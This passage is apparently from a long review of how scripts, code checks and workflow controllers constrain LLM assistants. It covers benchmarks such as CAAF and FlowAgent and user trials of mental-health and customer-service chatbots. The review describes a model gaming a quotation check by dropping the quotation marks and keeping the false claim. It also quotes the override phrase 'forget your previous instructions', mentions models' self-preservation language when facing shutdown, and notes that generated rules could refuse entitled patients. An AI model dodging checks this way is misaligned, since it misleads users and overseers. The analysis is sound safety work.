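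The main tests give a system tasks that have no solution and check whether it reports this. In one, a self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres, and the system has to choose a speed for five seconds later. The car must slow to 55 km/h or less to be able to stop within 30 metres, but it must still be doing at least 84 km/h to avoid braking too hard for the traffic behind.

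GPT-4o on its own chose an unsafe speed in all 30 runs. When given a hint to look for a contradiction, it found the conflict in 27 of 30 runs. CAAF, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini, found the conflict in all 30 runs without the hint.

The other task is to design a chemical reactor for making a drug ingredient. At least 95% of the starting material must react, impurities must not exceed 2%, and the mixture may spend at most 120 seconds in the reactor. Any two of these limits are compatible, but meeting the first two takes at least 157 seconds. Four more rules can all be met. Zhang ran each arrangement 20 times without a hint:

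| Arrangement | Runs that found the conflict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to apply the formulas itself and retry | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning, alone | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 with extended reasoning and the code checker | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the code checker | 0% |
| CAAF with GPT-4o-mini | 100% |
| CAAF with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% |

CAAF with GPT-4o-mini cost less than half a cent per run, compared with about 50 cents for Opus 4 with the checker.

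Zhang concludes that a deterministic checker is necessary but not sufficient for a cheap model. Haiku's results are good evidence that a checker is not sufficient. It had the real checker and still used all eight attempts in every run, moving between designs that each broke a rule. But it is doubtful that a checker is necessary, because GPT-4o-mini found the conflict in 19 of 20 runs without a code checker.

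The system's ability to recognise that no design will work, and then stop, seems to matter most. In CAAF, the reviewing model makes that judgement, so the step is not fully deterministic. For the car, ordinary code could make it by comparing the two speed limits.

Zhang also raised the sensor range in the car task to 90 metres, which gives the task a solution. CAAF found a safe speed in all 20 runs and never wrongly reported a conflict. But its first choice was right every time, so this test does not show that CAAF can turn a bad draft into a good one. The read-only marks are only text in a prompt, which a model can ignore, so the program has to test the locked values again.

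### When a second model does the checking

Zhang also replaced the code with models. In one arrangement, two models debated for three rounds, proposing solutions and criticising each other's. In the other, a second model reviewed the first one's work and could send it back up to three times. The models missed the conflict in all 80 runs across the two arrangements and two tasks. In 16 of the 20 debates about the reactor, they settled on a design with too many impurities.

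These models were fairly old and the two tasks were unusual, so a current model would probably catch more errors. It can still make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the text, particularly if both are copies of the same model. A code check can also be wrong, but a developer can find the fault by reading the rule or testing it.

Some checks need a model. Code cannot reliably tell that "a light breakfast is fine" contradicts a leaflet that tells patients to fast. The clinic could use code for checks that only need a lookup or calculation, and a model for the rest. The model should be able to block a draft that the code has passed, but not release one that the code has blocked. InfoQ's *Engineering Around Non-Determinism* recommends a mix of deterministic gates, evaluation judges and human review for AI-drafted reports of suspicious financial activity. This mix cannot guarantee the "zero-hallucination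 compliance" the article promises, because both the judges and the human reviewers can miss errors.

### How retries can defeat a check

When a draft fails a check, the program can either send a stored message in its place or return the draft to the model with the reason it failed. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study* criticises such retry loops as expensive, slow and uncertain to succeed. Retrying can also let through errors that a single check would have stopped.

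In another of Zhang's tests, GPT-4o-mini received an error message after each failure on the impossible car task. In 20 runs of five attempts each, it mostly switched between 55 and 84 km/h. Each change satisfied the rule named in the last message but broke the other one. Zhang warns that a system built around a flawed rule will converge on the flaw. Here, if the file had contained only the stopping-distance rule, the program would have accepted 55 km/h, and the car would have braked too hard for the traffic behind it.

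The same could happen with text. Suppose the clinic's program returns a draft with the message "quotation not found in leaflet". The model can correct the quotation, or it can remove the quotation marks and keep the false claim, and either version will pass. The model's weights do not change, so it learns nothing lasting, but it can infer from the error message what the check detects. Zhang's tests involved numbers, so they do not show how often this would happen with quotations.

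Retries weaken a check even if the model doesn't use the check's error messages. Suppose a check stops 80% of wrong drafts, and a patient asks something the model cannot answer correctly. The chance that a wrong answer gets through is 20% with one attempt and 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, with five independent attempts. The figure is lower in practice because real drafts resemble each other, but helpful error messages can raise it again.

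The clinic could allow one retry and then send a stored message asking the patient to phone. Staff should also test the rules before using them. Zhang recommends running each set of rules on known good and known bad examples, and having a person review the rules if a bad one passes. For the quotation check, the bad examples should include a false claim with no quotation marks.

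## Requests the script did not foresee

A patient booking an appointment may stop to ask about parking, change the day or bring up an unpaid bill. A dialogue flow can handle such a message only if its designer planned for it. *SemaClaw* (2026) makes the same point about workflow graphs, which can only express structures that someone anticipated at design time.

### How interruptions add transitions

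Suppose the clinic's booking flow has ten steps in a row, connected by nine transitions. The designer wants to let patients pause at any step, ask a question and carry on. That takes ten transitions to a question-answering step and ten back, which brings the total to 29. Letting patients return from any step to any earlier one to correct an answer adds another 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 transitions, because the second step has one earlier step, the third has two, and so on. The flow then has 74 transitions but still can't handle a patient who asks about a bill.

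The transitions back from the question step also all start from the same place, so the program has to store where the patient was, or the designer has to make ten copies of the question step. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017) explains that a transition in a state machine transfers control one way, whereas a subtree returns control to its parent. With Rasa's stack, the program similarly resumes an interrupted dialogue flow by itself, so the designer doesn't have to draw the 20 transitions, but someone still has to write a flow for bills.

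Iovino and colleagues counted this growth for their delivery robot. A state machine that ran four actions in a fixed order had 4 transitions, and one that could recover from a failure at any point had 18. They then made the robot recharge whenever its battery ran low, which can happen during any action, just as a patient can ask a question at any step. By their formula, adding this to a state machine with n actions takes n + 4 changes, which is 8 for four actions and 44 for forty. The behaviour tree also needed 8 changes for four actions, but would still need only 8 for forty.

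### FlowAgent: preconditions instead of transitions

Shi and colleagues, from Tencent and Fudan University, designed FlowAgent so that developers would not have to draw all these transitions. This is the system behind the hospital booking assistant that checks a proposed step before allowing it. The model can move freely between steps as long as it meets each step's preconditions. A shortened version of the hospital script looks like this:

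```
check hospital            needs: nothing
check department          needs: check hospital
search appointments       needs: check department
register appointment      needs: search appointments
announce the result       needs: register appointment
answer another question   needs: nothing
```

The last line lets the patient interrupt. Answering another question has no preconditions, so the model can do it at any time, and this one line replaces the 20 transitions.

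On each turn, the program tells the model which steps are unavailable and then checks what the model proposes. The model gets a fixed number of attempts per turn, and the program also limits repeated tool calls and conversation length.

A precondition specifies which step must come first, but not which hospital or other subject that step must have covered. If a patient switches from Hospital A to Hospital B, the earlier check of A's departments would apparently still allow a search for appointments at B. In a sample session, the model checks the new hospital after such a switch because the written procedure in its prompt includes that instruction.

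The final check may also miss a false announcement. According to the published prompt, the model returns either a named tool call or free text. The program can compare a tool call's name with the script, but free text such as "You're all set for Thursday" has no label identifying it as the announcement of a result. In the longer version of the hospital script, the message for a successful booking also has no precondition. The protection against false bookings is therefore less certain than the sample session suggests.

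### What happened when users interrupted

Shi and colleagues tested three kinds of interruption, in which users changed what they wanted, skipped steps or went back to earlier ones, or answered a question with something irrelevant. In one conversation, a user arranges to view a flat at 3 pm and then asks for 4 pm instead.

GPT-4o-mini played the users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether each conversation achieved the user's main goal. For comparison, the team also gave the agent's model the whole procedure in its prompt, written as plain text, code or a flowchart. These are the success rates with GPT-4o as the agent, using the best of the three prompt formats in each case:

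| Test set | Prompt only, no interruptions | FlowAgent, no interruptions | Prompt only, interruptions | FlowAgent, interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house, 6 procedures | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR, 24 procedures | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD, 26 procedures | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

When users interrupted, FlowAgent did almost twice as well as the prompts, but its own success rate fell by more than half on the in-house set and by about three quarters on the other two. Shi and colleagues call this decline "slight". The word better fits the drop in the share of subtasks completed, from 85% to 75% on the in-house set, but that measure includes progress on tasks that were never finished, such as a booking that leaves a patient without an appointment.

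The FlowAgent paper argues that rule-based flows are too rigid, but its main comparison does not include one. It shows that FlowAgent handles interruptions better than a prompt does, but not that it handles them better than a well-designed flow. The agents also ran on GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B, which are now old.

The team also tested single replies by giving Qwen2-72B part of a recorded conversation and scoring only its next turn. On the in-house set, FlowAgent passed 72% of interrupted turns and 68% of ordinary ones. Handling an interruption was no harder than handling an ordinary turn, partly because it needed fewer tool calls. The low success rates for whole conversations suggest that the agents had more trouble returning to the procedure and finishing it.

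To find out which controls helped, Shi and colleagues removed them and repeated the test with interruptions:

| Version | In-house | STAR | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 57.3% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Without the final check | 55.7% | 20.8% | 8.3% |
| Without the final check or the advice | 43.8% | 12.5% | 7.7% |

On two of the three sets, most of the benefit came from advising the model before it decided. The final check made a clear difference only on SGD. The paper does not explain why the full system scored 57.3% here but 32.0% in the main test with interruptions, so only the differences within this table are informative. Success rates also understate the value of the final check, because its main purpose is to block false announcements, and blocking one does not by itself get the patient an appointment.

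### Tests with newer models

In August 2026, Kang and colleagues retested FlowAgent with GPT 5.4 on the 40 telecom tasks they had used for PolicyGuide, their system with an outside checker. FlowAgent solved 35% of the tasks in all four attempts, compared with 25% for the agent alone and 67.5% for PolicyGuide. FlowAgent and PolicyGuide used the same graph of the company's policy, so a worse script cannot explain FlowAgent's lower score.

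A likely reason is that FlowAgent mainly checks tool calls. In telecom support, the customer carries out many of the steps, such as turning off airplane mode and reporting what happens. If the model skips one of these steps, there may be no tool call to check. PolicyGuide's checker instead reads the conversation.

PolicyGuide keeps a separate place in the graph for each request. If a customer with a faulty phone asks about a bill, the checker opens a second request at the start of the graph, and the program saves where the first one stopped. The tasks were not designed to test such changes of subject, so the 67.5% does not measure how well this works. Conversations with PolicyGuide took more than five times as long as with the agent alone.

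Customers can also disrupt a script by not having the information it asks for. Balaji and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, scoring how well the agent followed the procedure. It scored 0.31 with the whole procedure in the prompt and 0.53 with outside control by a state machine. The second score was still far below the 0.87 that the state machine achieved when the customer had all the information.

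*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 configurations of voice models on 428 interruptions. Each model had the workflow in its prompt and no outside program to keep its place. After a change of subject, a reply passed only if it dealt with the new topic and then returned to the workflow. Models passed 65% to 90% of these cases. They often failed when a user just said "mm-hm", because they started the sentence again instead of continuing it. OpenAI's models handled this correctly only 7% to 31% of the time.

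These scores are for single replies, so they should be compared with FlowAgent's 72%, not with its 32% for whole conversations. Tang and colleagues also found that 24 of 26 configurations became worse at advancing the task as conversations grew longer. This again suggests that a good reply to one interruption is weak evidence that the agent will finish the job.

None of these tests counts how often an interruption leads to a false statement. *SAGE* (2026) defines four errors that would help to measure this:

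- ignoring a value the user has given
- asking for the wrong item next
- confirming before the conditions are met
- recording a value that nothing in the conversation supports

*When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) creates test conversations by representing the user's goals as a set, then adding, deleting or replacing some of them. A patient might ask for a Thursday appointment and a text reminder, then change Thursday to Friday and drop the reminder. Because the correct result is known to be a Friday appointment without a reminder, a program can detect an agent that acts on an outdated request.

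### What to do when nothing matches

Suppose a patient choosing an appointment time asks, "Will my insurance cover this?" and the clinic's script has no answer. The designer can let the model answer, apply stricter controls to questions like this one, or have the system transfer her to a person.

The program can let the model answer any message that matches no rule and then return to the booking. Parlant's fluid mode works much like this. The patient gets a reply, but the model may wrongly tell her that she is covered by insurance. That mistake stays in the conversation, and the model may rely on it if she later asks whether she needs to pay. The designer can reduce the damage by giving the model relevant documents and preventing this branch from changing stored values, such as the patient's insurance status.

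Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, shows the risk of adding generated answers to a scripted system. It gained them in 2022, and in May 2023 the association behind it took it offline because it "may have given" harmful information. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) reports that less than a week earlier, the association had announced plans to replace its helpline staff with the chatbot.

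Stricter controls suit riskier actions. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of business agents, includes a customer-support system that works this way. Unsafe or out-of-scope requests get a fixed refusal. The agent can look up a customer freely, but riskier steps have to pass policy gates, which reject unverified identities, unsupported credits and legal promises.

Deciding what counts as risky is hard. Air Canada's chatbot changed no records when it gave Jake Moffatt false information about bereavement fares. A system that controlled actions strictly but answers loosely would have let that reply through, and it could also let through a false answer to the insurance question. A model or keyword list that sorts questions by risk will also make mistakes. It is safer to apply strict controls by default and relax them only for listed subjects such as parking. If the program fails to recognise a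 parking question, the patient gets an unhelpful reply rather than a false one.

One option is to pass the patient to a receptionist, who can check the patient's insurance. However, the model's reply can report a transfer that no program has made, just as it can report a false booking. CRM-Agent-Bench guards against this by requiring the reply to include the real case number, the case's status and the team that will handle it.

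Fixed text can also promise an action that the system cannot take. In FlowAgent's full hospital script, the assistant tells callers who ask for a nonexistent department that it will transfer them to a representative. None of the script's tools can make a transfer, so unless another system does it, the caller will not reach anyone.

The system also has to transfer people at the right time. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failed conversations. In 10 of them the checker transferred the customer too early, and in the other 8 the agent failed to make a necessary transfer. Early transfers add to the staff's work, and missed ones leave the model to improvise. If the model writes a summary for the receptionist, it can invent details, so the program should also pass on the original messages.

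### Does scaffolding only hide the fault?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that controls like these can mask hallucination but never cure it. They base their argument on the transformer, the design behind most large language models, and on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. In their view, people understand words as part of a world in which time passes and things matter to them, whereas a transformer only relates tokens to other tokens, so nothing in its design rules out a coherent sentence that cannot be true.

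Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a prompt that asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. A model may write a fluent answer even though Aristotle lived many centuries before Galileo and the same model can often give the correct dates for both men when asked directly. Retrieval or an outside check can catch this error but does not change the model, so they expect other errors whenever a prompt goes beyond what these controls cover. They compare scaffolding to the expert systems of the 1970s, which worked in narrow fields but were brittle.

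Their evidence is thin. They give seven examples of GPT-4 output and an experiment in which 12 models responded to the prospect of being shut down. The experiment counted language that suggested self-preservation, not factual errors, and did not compare models with and without scaffolding. They also claim that a transformer has no option to decline. It must produce tokens, but those tokens can be "I don't know", and models have often abstained this way in retrieval tests.

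A clinic could also reply that it only needs an assistant that does its particular job reliably, even if the underlying model remains flawed. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that scaffolding can produce competence in narrow domains. If the program copies the appointment time from the booking record into a template, the model cannot change that time, whether or not it understands dates.

This reply works only if the assistant stays within its stated job, and in many systems a model decides whether a message falls within that job. Suppose patients send 1,000 messages, of which 100 are outside the clinic's scope, and the model recognises 90 of those. The other ten go through the ordinary procedure and may get confident but wrong answers. The masking argument is strongest for these ten, because a good record on the 900 in-scope messages doesn't show how the system handles out-of-scope ones. The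 clinic has to test for this separately, using requests it never meant to handle.

### The work of writing and maintaining scripts

Covering more requests takes more work, but few studies measure how much. Balaji and colleagues had a model write ten customer-service graphs in under an hour, and they estimate that experts would need weeks to write comparable ones by hand. Five contact-centre workers then checked whether each graph was logical, coherent and suitably complex. Only four graphs passed every check by all five reviewers. Some of the others may have been too simple or too complicated rather than wrong, but a company would still have had to review the graphs before using all ten, and the hour covers only the writing.

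Even so, the work seems manageable for a large business. Balaji and colleagues report that their company's state machines handle more than 6,000 calls a day. They warn that such systems depend on a precise model of the business rules, which is hard to produce when the rules change often or are poorly documented.

Kang and colleagues also had a model write their graphs, from company policies with 28 to 50 separate requirements, and then checked the graphs by hand. They warn that a generated graph can repeat mistakes in the policy or add restrictions that are not in it. At the clinic, an added restriction could make the program consistently refuse a patient who is entitled to an appointment.

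Adding a fallback to a conventional workflow means editing the graph, redeploying it and restarting the affected workflows, according to *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026). The paper promotes an alternative that finds a new route automatically, so it has reason to stress the inconvenience. Leaving the edits to a model is risky. In *Chat2Workflow* (2026), most models produced worse workflows as users changed the requirements over several rounds, although the decline slowed in later rounds.

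A procedure written in the prompt is easier to edit. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) gives this as one reason for using plain-language instructions, which experts who can't program can understand and change. Dennis and colleagues found that a prompt also worked better than an orchestrator for a short procedure, so a prompt may be the better choice there. But a new sentence in a prompt can change the model's behaviour at steps the sentence does not mention. A receptionist can add a rule about referrals in a minute, but someone then has to rerun the test conversations for the whole procedure.

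## Studies with users of scripted, generative and mixed systems

Most tests of scripts so far have used simulated users or recorded conversations, which can't show whether people like an assistant or keep using it. Many studies with real users come from mental health, where scripts are still common. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that the vast majority of publicly accessible mental-health chatbots follow scripts written by psychotherapists, and that users in several studies found such chatbots repetitive and poor at handling open-ended messages. A language model might fix both problems if it can avoid saying anything harmful.

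### Woebot with and without a language model

Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience*, compared two versions of Woebot, a self-help chatbot for low mood and anxiety. In autumn 2023, they randomly assigned 160 US adults to use either a rule-based version (79 people) or one with generative features (81 people) for two weeks. All 15 researchers list Woebot Health, which makes the chatbot, as their affiliation.

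Both versions took users through the same short programme. Woebot asks how the user feels and why. If the user feels good, it asks for three things they are grateful for. If they feel bad, it asks about the problem, checks that it has understood, and moves on to an exercise in which the user picks out a negative thought, looks for distortions in it and writes a more balanced one.

In the generative version, the model wrote replies inside these steps. For example, when a user wrote that the day had been stressful and that they were depressed, the model replied that the stress seemed to have left them feeling down, and asked if that was right. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 did most of the writing, and a smaller model wrote for the gratitude exercise. Several checks surrounded each reply:

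1. A classifier looked for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the program offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to the model. The rule-based version had this classifier too.
2. Another classifier caught off-topic messages, such as gibberish or "forget your previous instructions", and the program steered the user back to the conversation.
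3. The prompt told the model not to diagnose, give medical advice, use offensive language or answer off-topic questions.
4. A content filter from Microsoft checked both the prompt and the reply for harmful language, including hate and self-harm.
5. Ordinary code checked that the reply had the required format and contained no word from a banned list.

Only the format and banned-word checks are simple rules, and none of the checks verifies a reply against a source.

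After the trial, two team members read all 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. No participant had a serious adverse event or any adverse event related to the chatbot. The classifier flagged worrying language from about a quarter of the people with the generative version and a sixth of those with the rule-based one. The trial had excluded anyone with a suicidal plan or intent, or a suicide attempt in the past year, so it provides little evidence about the people for whom a bad reply would be most dangerous.

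Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related hallucination occurred. Their review supports a narrower claim, because the reviewers checked for four kinds of forbidden content, not for false or unsupported statements. The reviewers noted four replies as undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. In the fourth, a user had said only that they felt "hungover", and the model replied that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". This reply passed the review, although the user had mentioned neither a good time nor memories. It was a small fabrication, and an unfortunate one if the user had a drinking problem.

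Users' experience was similar in most respects:

| | Generative version | Rule-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Problems that the chatbot described correctly, according to the user | 98% | 69% |
| Days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The trial was too small to establish that the two versions were equally good. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the true difference in satisfaction could be anywhere from about 2.5 points in favour of the rule-based version to 1.5 points in favour of the generative one. This range rules out a very large difference but not a modest one.

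The generative version was clearly better at describing users' problems back to them. Surprisingly, this did not make people more satisfied. Perhaps two weeks was too short, or people cared more about the exercises, which were the same in both versions. Most people also couldn't tell which version they had. 66% of the generative group and 34% of the rule-based group guessed correctly. If everyone picked one version or the other, about two thirds of each group thought they were talking to the generative one.

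### A simulated child for helpline volunteers

Woebot's script fixed the order of the exercises. Lilobot, a training system for new helpline volunteers, plays a bullied child who contacts the helpline. Its script also models what the child believes and wants. In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to Lilobot and compared the result with the original.

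In the original, the program matches each message from the trainee to a list of intents. If the trainee asks "How does that make you feel?", the program strengthens the child's belief that the trainee can be trusted, then picks one of four stored replies that suit the child's current state. Trainees have to follow five phases, starting with building rapport. If they don't, for example by proposing a solution straight away, the child may leave the chat.

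The new version uses Llama 3.2, a small open model, for three jobs:

- It matches the trainee's message to an intent, or returns "unknown".
- If there is a match, the program updates the child's beliefs and selects the four stored replies as before. The model then writes a new reply in a similar style.
- If there is no match, the model makes up a reply in the role of the child, without any stored examples. The original would have fallen back on a stored line about the child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school."

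Because the child is fictional, an invented detail is an error only if it contradicts the scenario or spoils the exercise. For example, the trainee may be meant to find out that the child hasn't told any adult about the bullying. If the model has the child mention a helpful talk with a teacher, the trainee will practise on the wrong problem. Such errors are most likely when the model has no approved response to imitate and makes up a reply.

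To measure realism, Al Owayyed and colleagues first had four people rate single replies without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 1 to 7, the model's replies averaged 6.30 and the human-written ones 6.28. The test was unlikely to reveal a difference, because most ratings were close to the maximum and the raters agreed little with each other. The model also recognised all 14 intents in 12 test messages, while the original system recognised 12 of the 14.

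Then 37 adults recruited online talked to both versions for 15 minutes each, in random order. The team slowed the original down so that both took equally long to reply. These are the average ratings, from −3 to +3:

| | With the language model | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Natural behaviour | 0.14 | −0.19 |
| Engagement | 2.01 | 1.84 |
| Attitude towards the child | 0.86 | 0.13 |

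The evidence for a difference is good for human-like behaviour and attitude, but weaker for natural behaviour and engagement. When asked to choose, 26 of the 37 users preferred the version with the model.

The paper also concludes that the new version "maintained pedagogical control", but it did not measure control. The claim rests on the design, in which the program still stores the child's beliefs and decides when the child leaves. The only data that bear on control are complaints about abrupt endings, which seven people made about the original and three about the new version. Some of these endings were intended, because the script has the child leave after certain mistakes by the trainee. Fewer complaints could mean that the model interpreted trainees more accurately, or that it let more mistakes pass.

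The team could easily have measured control directly by counting how often the model made up a reply and having someone compare those replies with the scenario. They could also have had testers skip the same phase in both versions to see whether the child reacted in the same way. The study also didn't measure what people learned, and a preference is weak evidence of learning. Visitors preferred Axelsson and Skantze's adaptive robot, for example, but did not score significantly better on a quiz.

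### How common these safeguards are

Woebot and Lilobot are more tightly scripted than most generative chatbots in mental health. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 of these generative chatbots, described in studies from 2023 to 2025. The most common safeguards acted on the model itself. Twelve systems used a fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on chosen examples, and nine relied on instructions in the prompt. Only five kept the model inside a rule-based therapeutic workflow, and four retrieved text from a curated collection. The review describes one system, TeaBot, that declines to answer when a classifier is unsure.

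Olisaeloka and colleagues write that systems with several layers of protection appeared to do consistently better than simpler ones. This is plausible, and some of the failures fit it. For example, HopeBot, which relied on its prompt, responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic reassurance. But the systems also differed in their models, their users and how closely people monitored them. None of the 21 studies used a validated measure of hallucination, and only two had a formal process for recording adverse events.

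One of those two was the trial of Therabot, in which clinicians supervised every reply and had to step in 13 times to correct inappropriate content such as medical advice. A chatbot that nobody monitors would have no such count, so it might look safer in a published paper.

Researchers would have to remove safeguards one at a time, as Shi and colleagues did with FlowAgent, to find out what each contributes. The review describes no study that did this and counted false statements. Campellone and colleagues suggest such an experiment for Woebot. Switching off a mental health system's self-harm classifier for real patients would be unethical, but a team could run recorded messages through each version without sending anyone the replies.

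### Ana and TeaBot

Espinoza, Cook and colleagues (2023) come closer to a direct comparison in *Supporting dementia caregivers in Peru through chatbots*. They built two versions of Ana, a chatbot for people in Peru who look after a relative with dementia. If a question is very similar to one in the database (a score of at least 0.9), both versions give the stored answer, which dementia experts have verified. Otherwise, both look for the most relevant document, and if none scores at least 0.8, they apologise and decline to answer.

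When a document does pass, the scripted version replies that it can't answer and links to the document. The generative version uses GPT-3.5 to write an answer from the document, and nobody checks that answer. Espinoza and colleagues themselves call this design potentially unsafe for healthcare.

Five carers tried both versions in the first study, and a longer 2025 article by Espinoza et al. reports results for seven. All seven preferred the generative version, even though they knew it might give them wrong information. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it 4.4 for making them feel understood, compared with 2.7 for the scripted version.

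Most of the carers' preference for the generative version of Ana probably came from something other than how it answers questions. That version also let carers write about their feelings and get a sympathetic reply, which was everyone's favourite part. The carers always used the scripted version first, and the researcher who had built both was present. With seven people and these differences between the versions, the study can't show that carers prefer generated answers to verified ones.

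Carers rated the generative version 4.3 for knowledge and the scripted one 3.0, although both drew on the same database. The generative version answered more questions, which is a good reason to rate it higher. But nobody checked whether the additional answers were right, and carers who have to ask how to handle a relative's hallucinations usually can't judge that. The ratings might have been just as high if GPT-3.5 had invented some of its advice.

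TeaBot helps students in Kyrgyzstan recognise distorted thoughts, such as assuming the worst. One model classifies the student's thought and another writes questions that challenge it. TeaBot's gate tests a score, as the abstention thresholds for retrieved documents do, but this score measures confidence in the classification. If it is too low, TeaBot tells the student that it is unsure. The gate can therefore stop TeaBot from challenging a reasonable worry that the classifier labels with low confidence, but not one that it mislabels with high confidence. Ana's gate, by contrast, tests only whether a document is relevant and does not measure how confident GPT-3.5 is in its answer.

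### Do generative chatbots help people more?

People may like a chatbot that does them no good, so some trials measure symptoms instead. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, combined 15 studies of depression and anxiety. They express each effect in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large:

| | Rule-based chatbots | Chatbots with a language model |
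|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The average effects are larger for generative chatbots, but their intervals run from substantial harm to very large benefit. Rule-based chatbots have a small, fairly well-supported effect on depression, while there are too few studies of generative chatbots here to tell whether they have one. The table mostly compares separate studies with different participants, because few trials have tested the two kinds against each other.

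Scripts can also work well for narrow tasks. In *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)* (Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues, 2026), eight patients with experience of substance use tried a scripted chatbot on 12 tasks, such as finding a support group. It scored 93 out of 100 for usability, where 68 is the usual benchmark. The team still rebuilt Suzy around a language model after ChatGPT appeared, partly because menus may not suit someone who is struggling to say what they need. Messages that suggest danger now go to a separate branch with scripted information on how to reach a person. Only experts have tested this version, so it has no comparable usability score.

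### Outside mental health

Clean comparisons with real users are even harder to find in other fields. *Chatbot for the Return of Positive Genetic Screening Results* notes that people using scripted chatbots about genetic tests wanted to ask their own questions. It recommends scripting the key information and using a model only for the remaining questions.

By far the largest experiment took place on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. One group supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and took over from it when necessary. The other group handled every chat themselves. The experiment therefore compared a model with people, not with a scripted chatbot. But the people also followed scripts: decision trees with set responses. The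 same standard procedures applied to chats that the AI handled.

Chats with the AI were shorter, and customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem, but they rated the AI chats substantially lower. Only 17% of all chats received a rating. The lower ratings are consistent with the preference for generative versions of Lilobot and Ana, because a model can seem more human than a scripted reply but still be less helpful than a person.

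In the experiment, workers usually kept up the quality of service when the program transferred a chat because the AI couldn't solve the problem. When it transferred a chat because the customer was already frustrated, they did less well and tried less hard, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Workers who chose to step in early limited the damage. A clinic's program should therefore pass a patient to the receptionist the first time it can't answer an important question, without waiting for the patient to get angry.

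### How many replies it takes to find a rare fabrication

Studies of this size can measure whether people feel understood, how long they keep using a chatbot and which version they prefer. They can easily miss fabrications that could seriously hurt someone, because these are rare.

The 2,207 clean replies from Woebot show how much a perfect record proves. If each reply has a probability p of containing a forbidden statement, and the replies are independent, the chance of seeing none in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

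p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 2,207, that gives about 0.14%, so the trial is compatible with a chatbot that breaks its rules in up to one reply in 740. But replies to the same person are not independent, because one unusual user can trigger several faults in a row, as the Spanish speaker did. If users are counted instead of replies, finding no faults among 81 users is compatible with up to 3.6% of users encountering a fault within two weeks.

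A team would need about 30,000 clean replies to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. At the trial's average of 27 generated replies per person, that means about 1,100 participants. The team would also have to repeat the count after changing the model, since text-davinci-003 is long out of date and its record is weak evidence of how a newer model would perform.

Adding participants would not help unless someone checks whether the replies are true. Users can't report a fabrication they don't recognise, and Woebot's reviewers accepted the remark about the hangover because their list of faults didn't cover it. Alibaba has enough conversations to find rare errors, but Wang and colleagues measured speed, ratings and repeat contacts. The company could take a random sample of the AI's chats and compare each statement about a refund or delivery with the customer's order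 record.
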